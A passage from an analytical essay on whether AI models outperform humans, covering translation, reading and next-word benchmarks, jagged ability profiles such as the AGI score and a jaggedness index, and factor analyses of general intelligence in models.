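PauseAI also credits Gemini 1.5 Pro with learning "an entirely new language" in half a minute. The language is Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people on an island in Indonesian New Guinea. Almost no Kalamang text exists online, so a model is very unlikely to have learned it in training.

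*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could translate Kalamang when given a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and about 400 sentences with translations. It scored their translations of new sentences with chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference, from 0 to 100. Tanzer also learned Kalamang from the same materials and took the test. He scored 51.6 when translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang, while the best model of the time scored 44.7 and 45.8.

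Gemini 1.5 Pro could process the whole book at once. Google reported in 2024 that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner, but clearly worse than he did into English. That is a remarkable result after a single reading, but the comparison was with one beginner, and no speaker of Kalamang took the test.

To find out what the model had learned from, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the benefit came from the examples, and the explanations alone helped little. A small conventional translation model trained on the same sentences did about as well as the language model with the book. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani.

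The experiment shows that a model can pick up patterns from a few hundred sentence pairs very fast, a useful ability that few people could match in thirty seconds. It doesn't show that the model can study an explanation of an unfamiliar rule and apply it, as a student of Latin does. Grammar explanations did help in some other tasks, such as labelling the parts of a word, so the model wasn't ignoring them entirely. The model also lost what it had learned when the context window ended, while the human learner could come back a week later and continue.

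### Reading comprehension

Claims that machines read better than people go back to GLUE, a set of nine English tests published in 2018. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. People averaged 87.1 points, and models passed that score within about a year. SuperGLUE, a harder successor, came out in 2019 with a human score of 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed that in January 2021, with 90.3.

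Nobody who used DeBERTa would have thought it read better than an educated adult, even though it outscored people on tests. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined why in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* The human scores often came from crowd workers who had answered only a small part of the test, so people and machines weren't always scored on the same questions. The workers had seen a few examples, whereas the models had trained on thousands. Some of the official answers were also wrong.

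Mistakes in a test's official answers can give a model an advantage over people. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect reader scores 95%. But if the annotators made the same kinds of mistake in the training examples, a model can learn to repeat them and score higher than the perfect reader.

Models could also take shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested BERT, a model that did well on one of GLUE's tests, on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, even though the first contains all its words. BERT wrongly classified it as following in most such cases. It had learned that sentences with the same words usually agree, which was true in its training data.

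Current models handle such sentences easily, so we can't judge them by BERT's mistakes. The weak human baselines still matter, because the claim that machines passed people at reading in 2019 or 2021 rests on them.

### Guessing the next word

Language models are trained to predict text, so they are likely to be at least as good at it as people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. In their first experiment, people who read the beginning of a web text guessed the next token correctly about 29% of the time, and even small models did better.

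A single guess is a crude measure, because a good predictor should also judge how likely the alternatives are. In the second experiment, people saw two possible next tokens, the real one and one chosen by a small model, and estimated the probability that each was real. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how well people's probabilities fitted the text, and people again did worse than GPT-3 Ada, a small model even by 2022 standards.

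This is one of the few language tasks at which models clearly outperform the people tested. Those people had little practice, while the models had trained on billions of examples, but practice seems very unlikely to close the gap with today's models.

However, predicting the next word isn't a task people normally do with language. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*: "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". The next word could be "deserved" or "expected". Someone who understands the sentence can't tell which the writer chose, but a model scores better if it assigns a higher probability to the more common word. It also gains points for predicting typing errors, advertising slogans and the layout of web pages. A person writing a letter chooses words to express what they mean, and guessing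 other people's words well is only part of that skill.

### Fluency and understanding

The dispute over whether models understand what they read and write also centres on prediction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text is about. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, he gave the example of a detective novel whose last page names the criminal. To predict the name, a model would have to follow the plot and the clues.

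In The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that fluent language doesn't show humanlike understanding, citing mainly the kinds of mistakes models make. They may answer a question correctly but fail when someone rephrases it, or summarize a real book accurately and then summarize a nonexistent one just as confidently. A person who understood the question or had read the book wouldn't make these mistakes. She adds that models can get the right answer for the wrong reason. One network that judged photographs of skin lesions had learned to associate rulers with cancer, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

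Mitchell also points to differences in how people and models learn. A child explores, handles things, asks questions and cares about the result, while a model only receives text. She accepts that text contains an enormous amount of information about the world, but concludes that whatever picture of the world a model has, it isn't like ours.

The best reply comes from experiments that look inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never shown a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could tell from its internal numbers which pieces were on which squares. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It was therefore using a representation of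 the board, not just statistics about which moves tend to follow each other.

The Othello result shows that a system trained only to predict sequences can form a model of what produces them, but it doesn't show how accurate a language model's picture of the world is. Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the training data covered it thoroughly. Text covers the world unevenly, so a language model could represent chess well and queues at a post office badly.

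Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "understanding". Mitchell is probably right if it means understanding the way people do, with a body and a stake in the outcome, and better test scores wouldn't change that. But if it means having an internal model of the subject and using it to give the right answer, then models understand some things, and each subject has to be checked separately. The argument about disempowerment depends only on the second meaning, since a system doesn't have to understand like a person to outperform one. But it also requires that understanding to hold up in unfamiliar situations, and Mitchell's examples are evidence against that. The Czech sentence about nurses shows the same problem on a small scale. The models had learned the masculine word and that men run in men's races, but they didn't connect the two until someone told them to.

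## How uneven are one model's abilities, and why?

Memory tests, translation contests and picture puzzles usually involve different models, so researchers can't simply combine the results to describe one model. They need a profile, which puts a single model's scores on many abilities side by side.

People usually call an uneven profile of abilities "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). In that study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 management consultants do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. On tasks the model could handle, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, those using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. People can't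 easily tell which tasks the model can handle, because tasks within and beyond its abilities may seem equally difficult.

In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, whose labels had served as the human score on ImageNet, used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solved complex math problems but ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick pointed him to the 2023 paper, which Mollick had co-written, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it before.

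### Ten abilities, ten points each

The best-known profile comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a higher standard than the median person. It scores models on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

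| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

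Each ability consists of narrower skills with their own points. In reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind some examples) is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to a rule that the model can only infer from feedback 1. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 induction points and the adaptation point. People grade the skills by hand, using sample questions and the best benchmarks then available. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores.

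A model gets no extra credit for exceeding the human standard. GPT-5 can answer questions on far more subjects than any person, but its knowledge score is 9 because it lost a point on culture, which includes current affairs. The total therefore measures only how far a model falls short of an educated adult.

The scores for working memory and speed seem to conflict with PauseAI's ranking, which lists working memory, reading speed and thinking speed as superhuman, but this is mostly because the table covers more kinds of each ability. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text, but only 1 point out of 4 for images and video and none out of 2 for sound. For speed, it got the points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for the other seven skills, which include reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. A model can be far ahead of people in one form of an ability and behind them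 in another, so even the scores in this table average over uneven parts.

### What the total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they grant that other weightings could be reasonable. The weighting makes a large difference to GPT-5's overall score. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points (97%) for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities closest to school subjects, but only 28 of the 70 points (40%) for everything else. From the same test results, someone who thinks school subjects matter most could therefore put GPT-5 close to human level, while someone who cares more about memory and perception could put it less than halfway there.

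Adding up the scores can understate a serious weakness. The paper compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that is right, GPT-5's zero for storing new information should hold back the whole system, but it lowers the total by only 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% with a zero for storage and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the full profile along with the total. Multiplying the ten scores would let a single zero bring down the whole total, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, hiding the large improvement between them.

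Burnell and colleagues make a different criticism, citing this work among earlier efforts that don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. A score of 100 represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, which many college graduates are not. Without scores for a representative group of adults, we can't tell how far a typical person would be from 100, or from GPT-5's 57.

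The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several stronger models by then. GPT-5's 4 points for vision predate the big gains that newer models with image tools made on BabyVision, the set of children's puzzles. The total of 57 dates from 2025 and is probably too low for the best models now.

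### When one ability stands in for another

A strong ability can make up for a weak one so well that users don't notice the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give two main examples. Developers put whole codebases or long histories into the context window because models can't store what they learned yesterday. They also connect models to search engines, partly because models can't reliably retrieve what is in their weights.

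According to the paper, such workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and aren't enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can find a published fact, but it doesn't give the model a growing memory of its work with a particular person. Hendrycks and colleagues think people who mistake these substitutes for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

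But people use substitutes all the time. An engineer who keeps careful notes and looks up formulas can still do the job. Burnell and colleagues choose to judge what a system accomplishes, not how, so a successful workaround would count. The exception is when a tool changes what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a model's memory if the model can search the internet.

Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do today's work should test it with its tools. To predict whether it could do longer or less familiar work, researchers have to find out where the substitute stops working. For example, they could give the same task to a model with notes and a person learning on the job over a day, a week and a month, since the one-day result alone would not show whether the model keeps up.

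### An adult intelligence test

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave leading models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. The test's publishers tested a large sample of the population, so any score can be converted into a percentile.

The study concentrated on three of the test's four areas. Most models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on working memory. They were consistently at or above the 98th on verbal comprehension, which covers vocabulary and general knowledge. Models that could take images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns. On an IQ scale, where the average is 100, these scores are about 139 or higher for working memory, 131 or higher for verbal comprehension, and 54 to 81 for perceptual reasoning. Such a large gap would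 be extremely rare in a person.

The high scores should be discounted somewhat. Models had an advantage on working memory, as they did in the digit-span test, because the list stayed in their context window. Questions about the meanings of words also suit a system trained on dictionaries and encyclopedias. The low scores seem to reflect a real weakness, at least for those models. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 no points for visual reasoning. But the models in the intelligence test date from 2024 or earlier, so their percentiles shouldn't be applied to current models.

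### Percentiles for ten faculties

Galatzer-Levy also helped write the framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

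The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics has no separate entry, and speed is a measure to report alongside the ten faculties. Mathematics and speed together make up a fifth of the AGI score, so a model with the same abilities could look stronger or weaker under this list than under that score.

Under the proposed procedure, researchers test a system on many unpublished tasks for each of ten faculties and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults. They then calculate what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical.

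Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks. In their view, a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample and do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though even a good sample can't contain the best people in every field.

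Even in the middle case, where a system is above the median on every faculty, its profile would be unusual for a person. The system beats half of the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If people's ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is higher because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it is still far below half.

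A profile of percentiles shows whether a system is ahead of people, but not by how much once it has passed everyone in the sample. A calculator that is slightly faster than the fastest person gets the same percentile as one that is a million times faster. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well the ten faculties predict success at real work.

### A number for jaggedness

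To measure unevenness itself, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, also led the work on the Levels of AGI scale at Google DeepMind. The calculation starts by expressing a model's score on each task as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

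z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores, which measures how much they vary. A result above 3 counts as 3, and one below −3 counts as −3. This clipping stops a single task, such as multiplying huge numbers, from dominating everything else. The index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores over N tasks:

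J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where zᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄ is the average of all of them. If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, J is 0. The highest possible value is 3, for a model that is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the rest. J measures only spread, so a uniformly terrible model has the same J as a uniformly superhuman one.

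Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics exam for American students who did well in an earlier contest, and ARC-AGI-1 is the first version of the ARC visual puzzles.

| | AIME score | AIME z | ARC score | ARC z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
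| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The standard deviation of people's scores was 3.5 problems on AIME and 22.8 percentage points on ARC. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are therefore (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 in mathematics and (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02 on the puzzles. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, which is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven, because it improved more on the puzzles, where the older model was weaker.

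The example illustrates the method but doesn't show whether models in general are getting smoother. Adding one more task could reverse the result. Suppose the profile also included remembering new information across sessions without external notes, and both models were at the lower limit of −3 on that task. J would then be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would be more jagged because it had improved on the first two tasks but not on the third.

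The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC, so any model with perfect scores on both has a J of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve on AIME. Even if its mathematical ability had grown enormously, the exam could not have measured the gain, and J would still have fallen as the ARC score rose.

The two tests also use different comparison groups. The human figures for AIME come from some of the best young mathematicians in the country, and those for ARC come from people recruited online. Most adults would solve few or no AIME problems. Compared with them, both models would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro.

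It is also unclear what counts as a high J, because people are uneven too. If people's scores on two tests were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about one person in five would have a J of at least 0.91, and one in thirty would have at least 1.50. Scores on such tests are usually related, so people this uneven would be rarer. A useful index would need many tasks, one comparison group and the distribution of J among individual people.

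Morris and colleagues suggest that the index could help people judge risk, but the relationship is unlikely to be simple. A very jagged system may be less able to act on its own because it depends on people to do what it can't. But it might still do great harm through one outstanding ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They therefore recommend tracking both a model's lowest level across its abilities and its individual peaks.

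### Easy questions with wrong answers

A profile gives a model one score for each ability, but the model's answers can vary within an ability, even between two attempts at the same question. Early in 2026, social media users shared models' answers to a question from someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking because the distance was short, even though the car had to get there too.

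Humanity's First Exam is a Google DeepMind benchmark of easy questions. To build it, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected model failures that people had shared on X and Reddit, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and failing it had to seem absurd for a system that can do advanced mathematics. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts.

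The top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the exam's strict measure, which requires consistent success on all four variants of a question. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure, which requires only one success in several attempts. The gap was much larger for some of the smaller, faster models. Among the 12 models the paper presents in most detail, all scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, but the lowest strict score was 18.6%.

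The models could therefore answer nearly all of these questions, but not every time. This inconsistency may need a different solution from the complete lack of an ability, such as storing new information. Letting models reason for longer helped considerably with questions about text and symbols, but much less with questions about images.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so the exam doesn't show how often models fail on everyday questions. A random sample of easy questions would produce fewer errors. The results will also go out of date quickly. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress over the previous six months and asks the public for new questions that current models still get wrong.

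Models look so uneven partly because people who write AI tests look for questions that models fail, while developers like to publicize the exams on which their models excel. Both kinds of result can be correct, but together they make the unevenness look greater than it would in a representative sample of tasks.

### Causes of the unevenness

Selective testing can't explain all of the unevenness, since on the same list of abilities GPT-5 went from 4 to 10 points in mathematics but stayed at 0 for storing information. Researchers have proposed several causes, each of which explains some gaps better than others.

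The most familiar explanation is training data. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models do best in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which all draw on vast amounts of it. Gaps in the data can also explain why models know more in English than in Yoruba, or read so many clocks as 10:10. They may also help explain the car-wash mistake, since people often write that short distances are good for walking but have little reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. More data of the same kind wouldn't give a model a lasting memory, though, because developers build and run the system so that its weights don't change in ordinary use.

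Reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards answers a program has checked, is another likely cause. Developers can use it on a huge scale in mathematics and programming, where software can verify an answer or run the code, but less easily for tactful advice or judgement about unusual situations. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make abilities more uneven by pushing models towards specific goals, and that more or different data in the first phase of training may make them more even.

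Both ideas are conjectures. GPT-5's gains in mathematics fit the first, but it differs from GPT-4 in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. Checkability can't fully explain the unevenness either, because a program can check the path through a maze or the number of blocks in a stack as easily as the answer to an equation, and models were still bad at mazes and counting blocks. Developers also have to decide that a skill is worth training. A better test would measure one model's abilities before and after each phase of training, which developers could do with the intermediate versions they already have.

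Moravec's paradox explains why the pattern surprises people. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at intelligence tests or board games but lacked a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to make these skills efficient in our ancestors. Seeing and walking therefore feel effortless to us, although they require enormous amounts of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it may require much less computation.

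The paradox fits the models' trouble with tangled lines and stacked blocks, but it fits other results less well. Recognizing speech is an old and effortless skill for people, and GPT-5 got full marks for it. The car-wash question needs no perception. The paradox is still a reminder that the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. Morris and colleagues stress that jaggedness is always relative to people. A model's profile might look less strange if we compared it with the data and training that produced it.

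Missing data, fixed weights, uneven training and lost visual detail are separate problems, and developers have so far mostly worked on them one by one. This weakens the claim that models lack only general cognition, because supplying that one capacity might not close all the gaps. The best reply comes from Morris and colleagues, who raise the possibility, against their own view, that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its weaknesses. Such a system could learn to read clocks if its only problem was having seen too few of them, but if its visual network discarded the position of the minute hand, it would also have to retrain or replace that network.

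## Does strength in some abilities show general intelligence?

If someone has an excellent memory, speaks several languages and is good at mathematics, we usually call them intelligent and expect them to do well at other mental work too. People who see models' strengths as signs of general intelligence apply the same reasoning to software. Good evidence supports this expectation for people, but it may not apply to models.

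### The common factor in people

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Researchers measure such links as correlations, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means either predicts the other exactly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that correlations between a wide range of mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Richard Haier, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who calls this pattern "the most replicated finding in all of psychology".

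When scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.5, one score gives a useful but far from certain prediction of the other. Suppose a person is at the 98th percentile in vocabulary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best guess for their score on a second test is about the 85th percentile, and they have an 88% chance of being above average on it.

Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, influences all the scores. These illustrative correlations show how statisticians extract such a common factor:

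| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

They first rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ, is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. Next, they find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The three tests are alike, so each gets a weight of 1/√3. The variance of the sum is (3 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2, where 6 is the number of correlations in the table, excluding each test's correlation with itself. This sum, called the first principal component, captures 2/3, or 67%, of the total variance, compared with 33% if the tests were unrelated.

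A related method, factor analysis, separates out what is specific to each test and would attribute 50% of the variance in scores here to the common factor. Ilić and Gignac put that share at 40% to 50% in real data from people.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reviews the research and notes that the factor predicts education, health and performance at work, and that different sets of tests produce almost the same factor. But this doesn't prove that a single ability causes the scores. Three unrelated skills, A, B and C, could produce the correlations in the table. If vocabulary depends equally on A and B, arithmetic on B and C, and puzzles on A and C, then each pair of tests shares one of its two skills and every correlation is 0.5, even though no skill contributes to all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind in 1916. Others think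 abilities become correlated because they help each other develop, as when good readers learn more mathematics from their textbooks.

We can predict how a person will do with little regard for why people's abilities correlate. The reason matters a great deal when the prediction is about a model, because a correlation that comes from human brains or schooling may not exist in software.

### Common factors in models

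Researchers have run the same analyses on models instead of people. An early one, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict text. The study covered 29 models, and comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance that the tests shared, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which a single scale of ability can't represent.

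Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public website, removed apparent near-copies, and analyzed the remaining 591 on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are higher than for people.

Part of this difference comes from the tests. None of them measured spatial ability, memory span or speed, and the three knowledge tests were so alike that they correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Many tests also had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than for people. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what models learned in training.

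In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) similarly found that the first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance among dozens of openly available models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later found a second component, which it jokingly named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. These models were better at acting as agents than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics and tasks with images.

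Krakauer looked at how the common factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with results on all five of his main tests, the first principal component captured 90% of the variance. It captured 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers specializing, for example by training models to write code. Each of these two groups contains only seven models, though, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the change.

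Krakauer also argues that models improve at some skills at the expense of others. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the calculation itself produces an average of around −0.25, whatever the models are like. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and if some are positive, others have to be negative. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, because they paired competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with programming. There may therefore be two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

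### Why everything rises together

Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, so the correlation isn't evidence that they depend on a common ability. Comparisons of AI models have a similar problem. Developers train each generation with more computing power and data, which raises scores on most tests at once. If a sample mixes old and new models, or small and large ones, almost any two abilities will be correlated.

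To correct for this, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each test rose with release date and analyzed only how far each model scored above or below that trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so much of the correlation remained. But correcting for date doesn't remove differences between large and small models released in the same month. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters explained about a quarter of the differences in general ability. Ilić and Gignac lacked data on other likely causes, such as the amount and quality of the training data.

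Even a perfect correction wouldn't make the inference from models' strengths valid, because a correlation across models doesn't mean that any one model's abilities are even. These invented scores show the difference:

| | General knowledge | Mathematics | Counting blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| Medium model | 70% | 60% | 4% |
| Large model | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| People | 60% | 50% | 100% |

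Across the three models, every correlation is exactly 1, and a single component captures all the variance. Yet the large model is far better than people at two abilities and very poor at the third. The analysis can't detect this because rescaling removes each test's average and keeps only the differences between models. If every model scored zero on an ability, such as storing new information, that ability would drop out of the analysis because the models wouldn't differ on it.

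This also reconciles the factor analyses with Melanie Mitchell's claim in The Yale Review that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. The factor analyses show that a model that beats another model at mathematics will probably also beat it at reading. Mitchell's claim is about whether a model that beats *people* at one task will beat them at a similar one. The models that took the Wechsler intelligence test did very well in verbal comprehension but very badly in perceptual reasoning. If the correlation between these two abilities in people is 0.5, only about one in 250 people at the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension would be below the 10th in perceptual reasoning.

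### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell made a broader version of the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that each success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. She takes the idea from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called it the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

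The comparison shows that progress on one task doesn't have to lead to general intelligence, but it can't show that a particular approach has reached its limit. Chess programs in the 1990s got better only at chess. Language models have improved at many tasks at once, so Mitchell's argument is weaker against them.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained why people so naturally infer broad ability from a single skill. If a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that they also know roughly how far someone can throw a frisbee and whether it is edible. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer either question. Today's vision-language models can answer both, but Brooks's warning against this inference still applies, because a model may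 explain how a car wash works and still advise someone who wants their car washed to walk there without it.

### Skill and learning a skill

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on any task is the wrong measure of intelligence, because with enough training data developers can produce almost any level of skill in a system that can't learn anything else efficiently. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues quote his alternative definition of intelligence, "skill-acquisition efficiency", in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). This definition accounts for what was built into a system, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

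Suppose two players reach the same level in an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours and the other after ten million practice rounds. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, provided neither started with knowledge that made the game easier.

That condition makes language models hard to assess. A model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context window within seconds, but only after training on trillions of tokens. The model learns very inefficiently if that training counts as experience, but it can look like a fast learner if the training counts as built in, like the results of human evolution. Both views are defensible, because training does some of what evolution did for humans and some of what school does.

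Chollet's distinction may also matter little to an employer who needs bookkeeping done, because developers pay for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as they can afford, however inefficiently it learned. The distinction becomes important when the work changes in ways that nobody trained the model for. General cognition, which models supposedly lack, is mainly the ability to handle such changes, so a long list of skills is poor evidence for it unless some of the tasks were new to the model.

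### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that all intelligent beings can be ranked on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so equally reasonable formulas might rank the same system above or below people.

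Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines abilities and failures in patterns we aren't used to. So neither a high score on an IQ test nor a ridiculous mistake shows whether a model is broadly capable. People fall for optical illusions, and that might look just as ridiculous to a being that didn't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI might never go through a humanlike stage, so anyone waiting for a system with a typical person's abilities, as a warning that something more powerful is coming, might never see one.

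Their case is less convincing where they appeal to human psychology. They follow Howard Gardner, known for his theory of multiple intelligences, in saying that different intellectual skills are poorly correlated in people, but correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 are not negligible. Their main point doesn't depend on this, because a correlation between abilities in people doesn't show that those abilities must go together in another kind of system.

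Some systems can be ranked even without a single scale of intelligence. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher however we weight the abilities. GPT-5 compares with GPT-4 in this way on the abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. A model and a person usually can't be ranked this way, because each is better at something. A generally superior model would come close to matching or beating people at everything, so general superiority would make sense even if intelligence has no single scale. But counting the tasks where a model beats people can't establish general superiority, because the tasks where it does worse matter too.

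### Are people general?

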